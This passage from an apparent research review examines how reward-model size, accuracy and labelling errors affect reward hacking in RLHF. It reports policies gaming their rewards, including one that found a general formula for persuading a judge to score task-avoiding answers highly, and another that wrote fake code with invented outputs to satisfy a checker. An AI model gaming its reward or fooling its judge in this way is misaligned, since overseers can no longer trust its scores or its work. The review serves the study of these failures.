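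The third method also learns, from the question, how much length should matter. A request to explain something in simple terms may call for a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic taste hot may not. This raised label accuracy by a point on the main model. But on two other base models, it was 0.3 and 1.2 points less accurate than no correction, though it still did better than the standard methods.

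A drop in label accuracy need not mean a worse reward model. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, saw a slight overall drop when they removed length bias from models trained on Anthropic's preference data. Accuracy fell on the 58% of pairs where the preferred answer was longer and rose on the rest. They point out that a program that only counted words would get every pair in the first group right. On other tests, correcting for length can raise scores. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) reports that correcting 33 existing reward models for length raised their RewardBench scores by 3.11 on average.

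#### Are labellers wrong to like long answers?

The lost label accuracy matters if labellers prefer longer responses because they want detail, since a reward model that ignores length then misses part of what they value. It doesn't matter if padding fools them, because the model has only become worse at predicting their mistakes.

Bu and colleagues can't tell from their own split of the data whether labellers wanted detail or fell for padding, because they count a pair as "length-sensitive" whenever the labeller chose the longer answer. Their comparison of policies doesn't settle it either. GPT-4o preferred the policy trained on the uncorrected reward to the one trained on length-balanced data by 45% to 25%, with the rest ties. It preferred the policy trained with question-dependent weighting to the uncorrected one by 37% to 28%. But these are an AI judge's preferences, and Zhang and colleagues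 found that GPT-4 usually favoured length and formatting more strongly than people did.

In the rewriting experiment, people chose the padded answer only a third of the time, so much of their apparent preference for length in ordinary comparisons is probably a preference for what longer answers contain. But when Wu and Aji had crowdworkers and experts judge deliberately flawed answers in *Style Over Substance*, some answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were merely short or ungrammatical. Labellers' preference for length therefore seems to be partly a reasonable wish for detail and partly a mistake, in proportions that vary with the question and with how carefully they read.

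Developers who treat every preference for length as a mistake can create the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using correct answers of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. An older model rewarded the padding. The developers of several leading recent models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and these models penalised the padding so much that they more often ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Adding a length penalty during policy training can also cause problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that such a penalty shortened answers but left the policy overconfident and less accurate.

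## Scaling experiments in which the labeller is correct by construction

With human labellers, researchers often can't tell whether a preference for long answers is a mistake. They can avoid the question by replacing the labellers with a fixed model and defining its judgements as correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses such a model to measure how exploitation changes with the size of the reward model. Its results are the best evidence that larger reward models are safer to optimise against. But because the labeller is correct by definition, the results don't show what happens when a reward model copies its labeller's errors.

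### A fixed model in place of people

Measuring exploitation precisely takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, therefore used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, which had learned from human comparisons, as their gold reward model. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same requests.
2. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they held back 10,000 for testing.
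3. They trained new reward models on the other 90,000. The smallest had 3 million parameters and the largest 3 billion.
4. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each new reward model, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and used the gold model to score the results.

As optimisation continued, the new reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows what a reward model with 12 million parameters selected:

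| Answers drawn | Selected answer | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

A score of zero means the starting policy's average score. Results for a single question jump around like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

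### Where the gain peaks

Gao and colleagues described these curves with two formulas. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d depends only on N. The gain in gold score is

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted to each curve, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty that earlier sections call β. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down.

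The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β, where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gain is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) At twice that distance the gain is back to zero, and beyond it the policy is worse than the one it started from.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers, with a gain of 1. If β falls to 0.2, the peak moves to d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and the gain rises to 1.25. A 20% fall in β lets developers select from nearly ten times as many answers before the gold score starts to drop.

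For both methods, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For best-of-N, α also changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, so the whole improvement came from the lower β. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β × e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

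Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects how badly a reward model scores answers unlike those it was trained on. Independent noise like that in the Gaussian model would slow the rise in gold score but never reverse it. If they are right, larger reward models did better mainly because they extrapolated better, and so had less estimation error where a policy is most likely to exploit it.

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the gold score well when they ran best-of-N with up to 60,000.

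#### What else changed the curves

Reward models of every size also improved with more labels once they had about 2,000 comparisons, and the larger ones generally improved faster. With fewer comparisons, they all did little better than chance. The comparisons had to be new, because training four times on the same ones didn't change the gold score.

The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This comparison covers only two sizes, and neither policy was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for policies that can do so.

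A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any distance from the starting policy. It only made training settle sooner, much like stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out labels withstand best-of-1,000 sampling equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If this held with human labellers, developers could judge how safe a reward model is to optimise from how well it predicts held-out labels.

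### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one. It concludes that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move from its starting point.

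The argument starts from a simplified world in which every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n such answers is about σ√(2 log n) above average. Two limits follow:

- **The budget.** A policy that always picks the best of N draws has a KL divergence of roughly log N from one that picks at random. A budget of K therefore allows it to pick the best of about e^K answers, for a gain of at most σ√(2K).
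- **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If a fraction p of them are relevant to a given request, the policy has information about roughly 2pM candidates and can expect only an average reward from any other. Its gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The smaller limit applies. If one answer in 100 is relevant, the data limit is 3.26σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.45σ with a million, so a hundred times as many labels raise that limit by only 37%. The researchers also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of these limits.

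They advise letting the budget K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the labels, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-N, K is close to log N − 1, so a developer who doubles the number of comparisons can also double N. The advice gives only a rate of growth because p is hard to measure. The warning about over-optimisation comes from experiments with real reward models. In the theory, too large a budget does no harm, because the proofs use a reward model that makes ideal use of the comparisons.

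#### The test with a 70-billion-parameter labeller

To test the formula, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained model, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score at any N.

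For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M, so returns diminish very fast. A curve based on log M accounted for 99.0%, which is too close for this experiment to distinguish the two. For the larger reward models, with noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √log M.

The researchers used the three sizes to check that the same shape of curve fits each one, not to test whether larger reward models produced larger gains. The evidence on size therefore still comes mainly from Gao and colleagues.

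They also repeated the test with noisy labels, drawn at random using the Bradley–Terry probabilities. This changed 33.6% of the labels, but the curve still fitted well. Such noise is fairly harmless because the answer with the higher gold score is still labelled better more than half the time. The best possible predictor of the noisy labels therefore ranks answers in the same order as the gold model.

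*Checking the Checkers* gives the equivalent result for automatic checkers that mark each answer right or wrong. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at rate ρ⁻, and these errors are random, the training signal is multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With both rates at 20%, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The gap is 0.6 instead of 1, but it still favours right answers, and the policy can't learn to trigger random mistakes.

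### The error that the design leaves out

In all these experiments, the gold model is both the labeller and the target, so the systematic labelling error b is zero by definition, and anything a policy exploits must be estimation error. On noise-free labels, label accuracy and target accuracy are the same number. The experiments can show that larger reward models leave less estimation error to exploit, but not whether they copy more labelling error.

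Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and give the robot hand as one example of the labelling errors their experiments leave out.

In the riddle example, the gold model scored "pothole" slightly above "sponge", the usual answer. Most people would call that a mistake, but the experiment treats it as the truth. A larger reward model that learned to prefer "pothole" would therefore have higher label accuracy, and a policy that gave this answer would receive a higher gold score.

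Gold models may well share people's more general biases, because developers often train them on human choices or build them to imitate people. The simulated labellers in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for testing training methods cheaply, preferred the longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 62% for people. They preferred answers with lists 63% of the time, compared with 69% for people. When such a labeller also defines the target, a policy that exploits its preference for longer answers appears to be improving.

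If we replace the gold model with real people, these curves therefore predict how much people will approve of a policy's answers, which isn't the same as how good the answers are. In the earlier Gaussian example, a gold-model experiment would have measured only the labellers' scores, so the finer model would have wrongly appeared better.

Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model trained on new labels for each, adds βd log k to the gold score, provided that α and β stay the same and the distances covered add up. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to about 3.2. This estimate also assumes a labeller that is always right, so it doesn't cover mistakes that people would repeat in every round, as with the robot hand.

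#### How widely researchers rely on it

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) includes a table of published findings on whether various risks grow or shrink as models get larger. Under reward hacking, the only evidence about the size of reward models is the result from Gao and colleagues, which the table lists as an improvement with scale. The other entries concern the size or ability of the system being trained, and one shows the opposite trend, with more capable agents often exploiting badly specified rewards more. Canale suggests gold reward models as one of three methods for measuring reward hacking in future. A developer who used only that method to choose the size of a reward model would never see it copy labelling errors, because the gold model's labels are correct by construction.

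Many recent experiments use the same design. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* uses it to test ways of limiting optimisation, with reward models of 44 million parameters, up to 80,000 comparisons and random noise in 25% of the labels. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses it to define a successful attack as one where the reward model scores an answer above average and the gold model scores it far below average. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* extends the design to judges that write out a verdict.

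*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) adds an outside check, counting a policy as "hacked" if the gold model rates it as improving while GPT-4 rates it as getting worse. This check could reveal that a policy is exploiting quirks of the gold model that GPT-4 doesn't share. But the study still treats the gold model's ratings as accurate when the two disagree.

### Planting a known error in the labels

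With a fairly small change, researchers could use this design to test for copied labelling errors. The gold model would still define the target, but a separate labeller would compare answers using the gold score plus an error they chose. For example, the labeller might add 0.5 points to any answer containing a list. If a plain answer has a gold score of 0.6 and one with a list has 0.3, the labeller would score them 0.6 and 0.8 and prefer the worse answer.

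Researchers would then train reward models of several sizes on these labels, optimise a policy equally hard against each, and score the results with the original gold model. They could measure label accuracy and target accuracy separately, and estimate how much of the bonus each reward model had learned. They would also need a second set of reward models trained on unbiased labels, because larger models have less estimation error even without the bias. If the larger models' advantage shrank or reversed only with the biased labels, the likely cause would be that they had copied the bias. Researchers should also vary how subtle the planted error is, since even a small model can detect a list.

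Several studies contain parts of this experiment. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an automatic checker and kept the true answers separate. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and compared several kinds of error:

| Error planted in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower improvement, similar final level |
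| Rejects right answers in a certain format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

The two keywords had different effects because the models learned different behaviours along with them. With "Certainly", they put the word at the start and mostly still worked through the sum correctly, while with "python" they wrote something resembling computer code and then made up its output.

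The checker's initial error rate didn't predict how badly training would go. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker at first accepted very few wrong answers, because the policy learned to produce the wrong answers the checker accepted. In one comparison, errors on both sides of the right answer only limited progress, while fewer errors, all on one side, led to collapse.

This is strong evidence that systematic errors can do damage that random ones don't, so the noisy-label tests with gold models offer little reassurance about human bias. But Egashira and colleagues put the errors straight into the reward instead of having a reward model learn them from labels, so the experiment doesn't show which errors a larger reward model would copy.

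*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar method to open-ended writing tasks, where a language model scores answers against a list of criteria. The researchers add a bonus directly to the reward whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature, and they control how much of the bias the reward contains by setting the bonus's size. The score without the bonus serves as a reference.

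In Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, a model does learn from a labeller with a known bias. The method combines many cheap, possibly biased labels with a few trusted ones. In theory, the best weight on the trusted labels, when cheap ones are plentiful, is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B measures how far the cheap labels pull training in the wrong direction, n is the number of trusted labels in each training step, and S measures their random variation. A weight of 1 removes the bias completely but keeps all the noise of a small sample. If B² equals S/n, the best weight is one half, and with nine times as many trusted labels it rises to 0.9.

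In a simulation, the researchers compared an unbiased labeller with one that had a bias of 0.5. Models did best when they learned almost entirely from the cheap labels if the labeller was unbiased, and from a mixture of cheap and trusted labels if it was biased. This comparison varied the labeller's bias and the weights, but not model size. Repeating it with reward models of several sizes would show whether larger ones need more trusted labels because they copy more of the bias, or fewer because they copy less.

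## More accurate judges that trained worse policies for other reasons

When the same gold model provides the labels and serves as the target, the reward model has no labelling errors to copy. Some experiments with this setup have still found that more accurate reward models trained worse policies.

### Judges that reason before they answer

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained language models to judge short stories. Each judge reads two stories written for the same prompt and picks the better one. "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while "answer-only" judges give it immediately.

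The gold judge was an answer-only model with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes on 21,000 pairs of stories. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers used its verdicts to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A policy then wrote two stories for each prompt, one smaller judge chose between them, and training made the chosen story more likely and the other less likely.

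On pairs of human-written stories, thinking judges predicted the gold judge's verdicts better than answer-only judges did at every size. But answer-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, with each policy measured at its best point. The policies they trained led by an average of 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons.

The thinking judge with 4 billion parameters had the most striking failure. Training raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, but a policy trained on its choices climbed to 803 Elo and then fell to 501, while its rating from the thinking judge kept rising. Under the gold judge, the final policy would lose about 85% of comparisons with the version that scored 803. A policy trained with the same judge before the judge had any training finished higher, at 542. Ten steps earlier, the more accurate judge's policy led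 by 577 to 414, so the final order may be luck and is a less reliable result than the fall from 803.

That fall is a sign of estimation error. The thinking judge predicted the gold judge well on human stories but badly on the stories the policy learned to write. Reddit voters' mistakes can't explain the fall, because the gold judge defines what counts as a good story here.

It is less clear why thinking judges were more vulnerable. Raychev and colleagues suggest that, because training rewarded only the verdict, these judges may have learned reasoning that led to correct verdicts on human stories but was unreliable elsewhere. But thinking judges were also trained by reinforcement learning, while answer-only judges directly imitated the gold judge's verdicts.

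Answer-only judges may also have had an unfair advantage. The gold judge was an answer-only model from the same family, so the answer-only judges may have shared its quirks on unfamiliar stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line, which few readers would consider good writing. When a different and much larger judge compared stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from the answer-only policies in 42 of 80 cases, or about half.

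Larger judges still generally trained better policies. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, training with answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters produced average ratings of 1467, 1513 and 1630 over the five best points of each run. The trend also held overall for thinking judges, although the 14-billion-parameter judge did slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. The effect of size is therefore consistent with the scaling laws of Gao and colleagues. The apparent paradox comes from how the judges reached their verdicts and how they were trained.

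Training the judge for longer didn't always help either. In a separate run, a thinking judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy.

### A policy that learned to fool the gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a similar design and got the opposite ranking. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. Training on its scores greatly narrowed the gap between reasoning and direct judges in how well they agreed with it. Policies trained on direct judges showed the familiar rise and fall in gold score, while those trained on reasoning judges reached very high gold scores.

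They did this without giving good answers, because they had found a general formula for avoiding the task while persuading a judge to give a high score. The formula worked on the gold judge, even though the researchers had added an instruction to guard against such tricks. It also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which grades responses for a public benchmark. On that benchmark's creative-writing prompts, a policy with 8 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

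If we treat the gold judge as a labeller and a useful answer as the intended target, the policy exploited a labelling error. The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and Liu and colleagues found that the judges needed this reasoning to succeed. By learning to reason like the gold judge, they may also have learned its tendency to overrate this kind of answer.

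This result is closer to the feared effect than the story experiment is, but it doesn't establish that effect. The reasoning judges weren't much better than the direct judges at predicting held-out labels, so we can't attribute the exploitation to label accuracy. The policies trained on direct judges also exploited errors, and we can't determine which policies gave more useful answers from the scores of judges that can be fooled.

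The difference in training may explain why the two experiments disagree. The gold judge for the stories gave no reasoning, so the thinking judges had none to imitate and had to develop their own.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (2026) found that the label accuracy of judges that write out verdicts was only weakly related to the quality of the policies they trained. A stricter score, which also checks the judge's reasons, correlated with policy quality at 0.947 on one dataset. Checking reasons should help with judges that are right by accident, but it helps less when the reference's own reasoning can be fooled, as it was in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

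### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. The policies were three sizes of model from T5, an older Google family of language models, trained to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models judged whether the answers were relevant, factual and complete.

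To get reward models of different accuracy, the researchers trained them for different numbers of steps:

| Quality judged | Training steps | Reward model's accuracy | Evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

They trained policies against these reward models and stopped a run if the policy drifted too far from its starting point. Independent reward models (the evaluators in the last column) then scored the policies. For all three qualities and all three policy sizes, the best result came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

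The evaluators are the main weakness of this experiment. They were barely more accurate than the best reward models tested, so a policy may have scored highest partly because it suited an evaluator's errors. If the evaluators also learned from similar human labels, they couldn't reveal errors copied from those labels either.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting, but their measurements don't support a single mechanism. The reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. Its policy stayed closer to the starting point for relevance and moved further away for completeness and factuality.

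Luck may also have played a part. If someone trains policies on 20 reward models and the results are noisy, the most accurate one often won't produce the best policy, even when accuracy helps on average. All the reward models had the same size and architecture, so the paradox is about how long to train a reward model, not how large to make it.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy poorly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to low reward variance, which means that the reward model gives similar scores to the answers a policy is likely to produce.

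Suppose a policy can give three answers, and two reward models score them as follows:

| Answer | Starting probability | True value | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10% | 1 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 10% | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Poor | 80% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

The accurate model ranks all three pairs correctly. The other ranks the poor answer above the fair one, so its accuracy is 2/3.

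In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, each answer has a weight, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these weights. A small training step changes each weight in proportion to

probability × (score − average score)

With the accurate reward model, the average score is 0.503. The excellent answer's weight rises by 0.1 × 0.017 = 0.0017 and the poor answer's falls by 0.8 × 0.003 = 0.0024, so the excellent answer gains 0.0041 relative to the poor one. With the less accurate reward model, the average score is 0.18 and the same calculation gives a gain of 0.146, so at first the policy learns to prefer the excellent answer about 36 times as fast.

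Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 50 would solve the problem here, and researchers normally put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But rescaling won't help much if most of a reward model's range separates all three answers from gibberish that the policy almost never writes.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound rises tenfold. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one.

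They tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the gold model. Five reward models learned from its labels, on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. For a sixth, they took the gold model and squeezed its scores together without changing their order:

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Reward variance |
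|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Gold model, scores squeezed together | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| Gold model | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

The squeezed gold model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, a learned reward model worked better than the gold model. After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the comparison included a reward model built to be accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, 0.94.

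This advantage is limited to short training runs. With more training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there, however close together its scores are.

So within a fixed training budget, an accurate reward model can produce a worse policy than a less accurate one without causing reward exploitation. If the policy's true quality is still rising slowly when training ends, the policy has learned too little, rather than learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

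#### Errors that speed up learning

Some errors can even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives the best one. Suppose the best answer has a true value of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a value of 0.8 and a probability of 40%, and the remaining answers have a value of −1. The average value is −0.26, so by the same rule a training step raises the mediocre answer's weight by 0.4 × 1.06 = 0.424 and the best answer's by only 0.01 × 1.26 = 0.0126.

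The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre answer first. Once it gives that answer almost every time, the scores barely vary and learning nearly stops. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1 would steer the policy towards the best answer sooner. The researchers proved that the time saved grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability shrinks.

They saw a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two formatting rules at once. When the model earned half the reward for each rule, it sometimes learned only the easier one, but it learned both when it was rewarded only when it followed both. In other cases, the model learned both rules quickly from partial rewards but failed to learn them from all-or-nothing ones.

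Shang and colleagues then trained four language models against each of 13 reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in gold score stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They also tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when the rejected answers score below the policy's average, since training would push the policy away from those answers anyway. This version was usually a better predictor of the gain than ordinary accuracy, but still a weak one.

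### Equal accuracy, different results

Two reward models can also make the same number of mistakes but do different amounts of damage. With the earlier three answers, worth 10, 6 and 0, one reward model might swap the two worst and another might swap the two best. Both get two of the three pairs right, but best-of-3 returns the answer worth 10 with the first model and the answer worth 6 with the second. A random pick averages 5.33, so the second model achieves only 14% of the possible improvement over random.

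Wen, Lou and colleagues found that similarly accurate stand-ins for the gold model often gave quite different results. They measured those results in much the same way, dividing the gain from optimising a stand-in by the gain from optimising the gold model directly. Their further tests suggest that the differences depend partly on which answers a stand-in misjudges.

For best-of-N, accuracy predicted the result best when the test pairs compared middling answers with poor ones. For reinforcement learning, it predicted best when they compared top answers with middling ones. The researchers think this is because reinforcement learning pushes the policy further, so it produces more answers that the gold model rates highly. Mistakes about poor answers then matter less, because the policy no longer writes them.

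The subject of the questions mattered too. Under best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics questions, compared with only 0.28 for accuracy on safety pairs. Under reinforcement learning, even accuracy on mathematics pairs hardly predicted mathematics results, with a correlation of 0.15.

The errors in these labels were random, so a shared human bias didn't cause the differences. If labels are biased, though, a judge could copy an error about the kind of answer that a policy will eventually write, and that one error could likewise outweigh the benefit of correcting many harmless mistakes elsewhere.

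### Larger judges that approve weak proposals

Overall accuracy can hide a shift from one kind of mistake to another. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge 1,099 proposals for machine-learning research. They extracted the proposals from papers submitted to a major conference and removed the results. They classed each proposal as sound or weak based on the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers had given the full paper.

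Within one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, larger models recognised more of the sound proposals but also approved more of the weak ones. The first two columns of figures come from the benchmark, and the others follow from them:

| Parameters | Sound proposals approved | Weak proposals approved | Overall accuracy | Estimated chance of ranking a sound proposal above a weak one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
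| 2 billion | 71.8% | 69.0% | 55% | 52% |
| 35 billion | 92.8% | 80.8% | 62% | 66% |
| 122 billion | 90.6% | 73.4% | 64% | 69% |

As the judges grew from 2 to 35 billion parameters, their accuracy rose by about seven points, while their approval of weak proposals rose by nearly twelve. An AI system rewarded for getting proposals approved would get weak ones past the larger judge more easily. The trend didn't continue to the largest model.

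The last column shows why this is less alarming than it looks. Its values are calculated by assuming that a judge gives each proposal an internal score, that these scores follow normal distributions of equal width for sound and weak proposals, and that the judge approves anything above a threshold. Under those assumptions, the 35-billion model was better at telling sound proposals from weak ones but had a much lower threshold. A low threshold is a serious problem when a judge decides which experiments to run, but it matters less in a reward model, because raising every proposal's reward by the same amount doesn't change their ranking.

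Instructions could also move the threshold. When Ho and colleagues told 12 models from several companies to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, their average approval rate dropped from 74.0% to 19.9% for weak proposals, but also from 91.8% to 36.2% for sound ones.

The Qwen models were not trained on the reviewers' scores, so they didn't copy their leniency from errors in those scores. Ordinary training to follow instructions doesn't seem to be the cause either, since a 35-billion-parameter model without that training approved almost the same share of weak proposals. Nobody trained a policy against these judges, so the benchmark shows a weakness that a policy might exploit, but not what would happen in training.

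### Judges that share the policy's mistakes

A judge may also miss an error because it would have made the same one. Suppose a judge and a policy each get 10% of questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the judge is wrong about a tenth of the questions the policy gets wrong. If half of their mistakes coincide, the judge accepts half of the policy's wrong answers, even though its accuracy is still 90%.

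*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures this overlap with a score of the form

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. The score is zero for independent models and rises as they give more of the same wrong answers. It also takes account of how confident each model is.

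Among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Nine models then judged other models' free-form answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the answering model's real accuracy. For example, one 72-billion-parameter judge marked a smaller model from its own family as correct 71% of the time and a more capable model from another family as correct 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller model was correct 41% of the time and the more capable model 51%.

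This suggests that a stronger judge and a stronger policy could share more blind spots, so that the policy would earn undeserved reward without having to search for a loophole. If people correctly label examples that fall in the shared blind spots, the judge's mistakes there are estimation errors, which more labels should reduce. If the labels come from another AI model with the same blind spots, the mistakes are labelling errors, and better training on those labels would not correct them.

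The same data also include some evidence for larger judges. In the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation between similarity and marks, after controlling for accuracy, fell from 0.60 for the 7-billion-parameter judge to 0.42 for the 72-billion-parameter one. It fell from 0.65 to 0.45 between Llama 3.1 judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but stayed at 0.65 for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Larger judges' marks also tended to follow real accuracy more closely. These are correlations on questions with known answers, and the study didn't train a policy against any of the judges, so it doesn't show whether the growing overlap in mistakes would outweigh the larger judges' better marking.

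## Choosing what to measure and what to scale

A developer considering a larger reward model usually trains a few sizes and measures each one's label accuracy on held-out comparisons. This shows how much of the labellers' judgement each size has learned, but not how much of that judgement was mistaken, because the same labellers supplied the test labels.

Suppose labellers pick the worse answer in 10% of pairs, and two reward models side with them at these rates:

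| Reward model | Sides with labellers when they are right | Sides with labellers when they are wrong | Label accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 75% | 50% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Large | 80% | 90% | 81% | 73% |

With the larger model, label accuracy rises by 8.5 points and target accuracy by half a point. Although this looks like a clear improvement, the larger model now prefers nearly all the answers that fool labellers, so a policy gains by producing them.

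If labellers are wrong on a fraction w of pairs, and the reward model sides with them on a fraction a of those pairs, then

label accuracy − target accuracy = w × (2a − 1)

As reward models grow, the number to watch is *a*. Developers can measure it only on pairs that have both an ordinary label and a known answer. If labellers err 10% of the time, 2,000 such pairs would contain about 200 mistakes, enough to estimate *a* to within about 7 percentage points.

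### Why agreement between labellers is not enough

Companies often check labels by having several people judge the same pair and comparing their choices. This catches careless labellers but often misses mistakes that labellers share.

If five labellers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, any two of them agree on 68% of pairs, and a majority vote of all five is right 94% of the time. If the five instead all get the same 20% of pairs wrong, they always agree, but their majority vote is right only 80% of the time. An agreement check would rate this second group as perfect, and would flag a sixth labeller who didn't share their mistake as unreliable.

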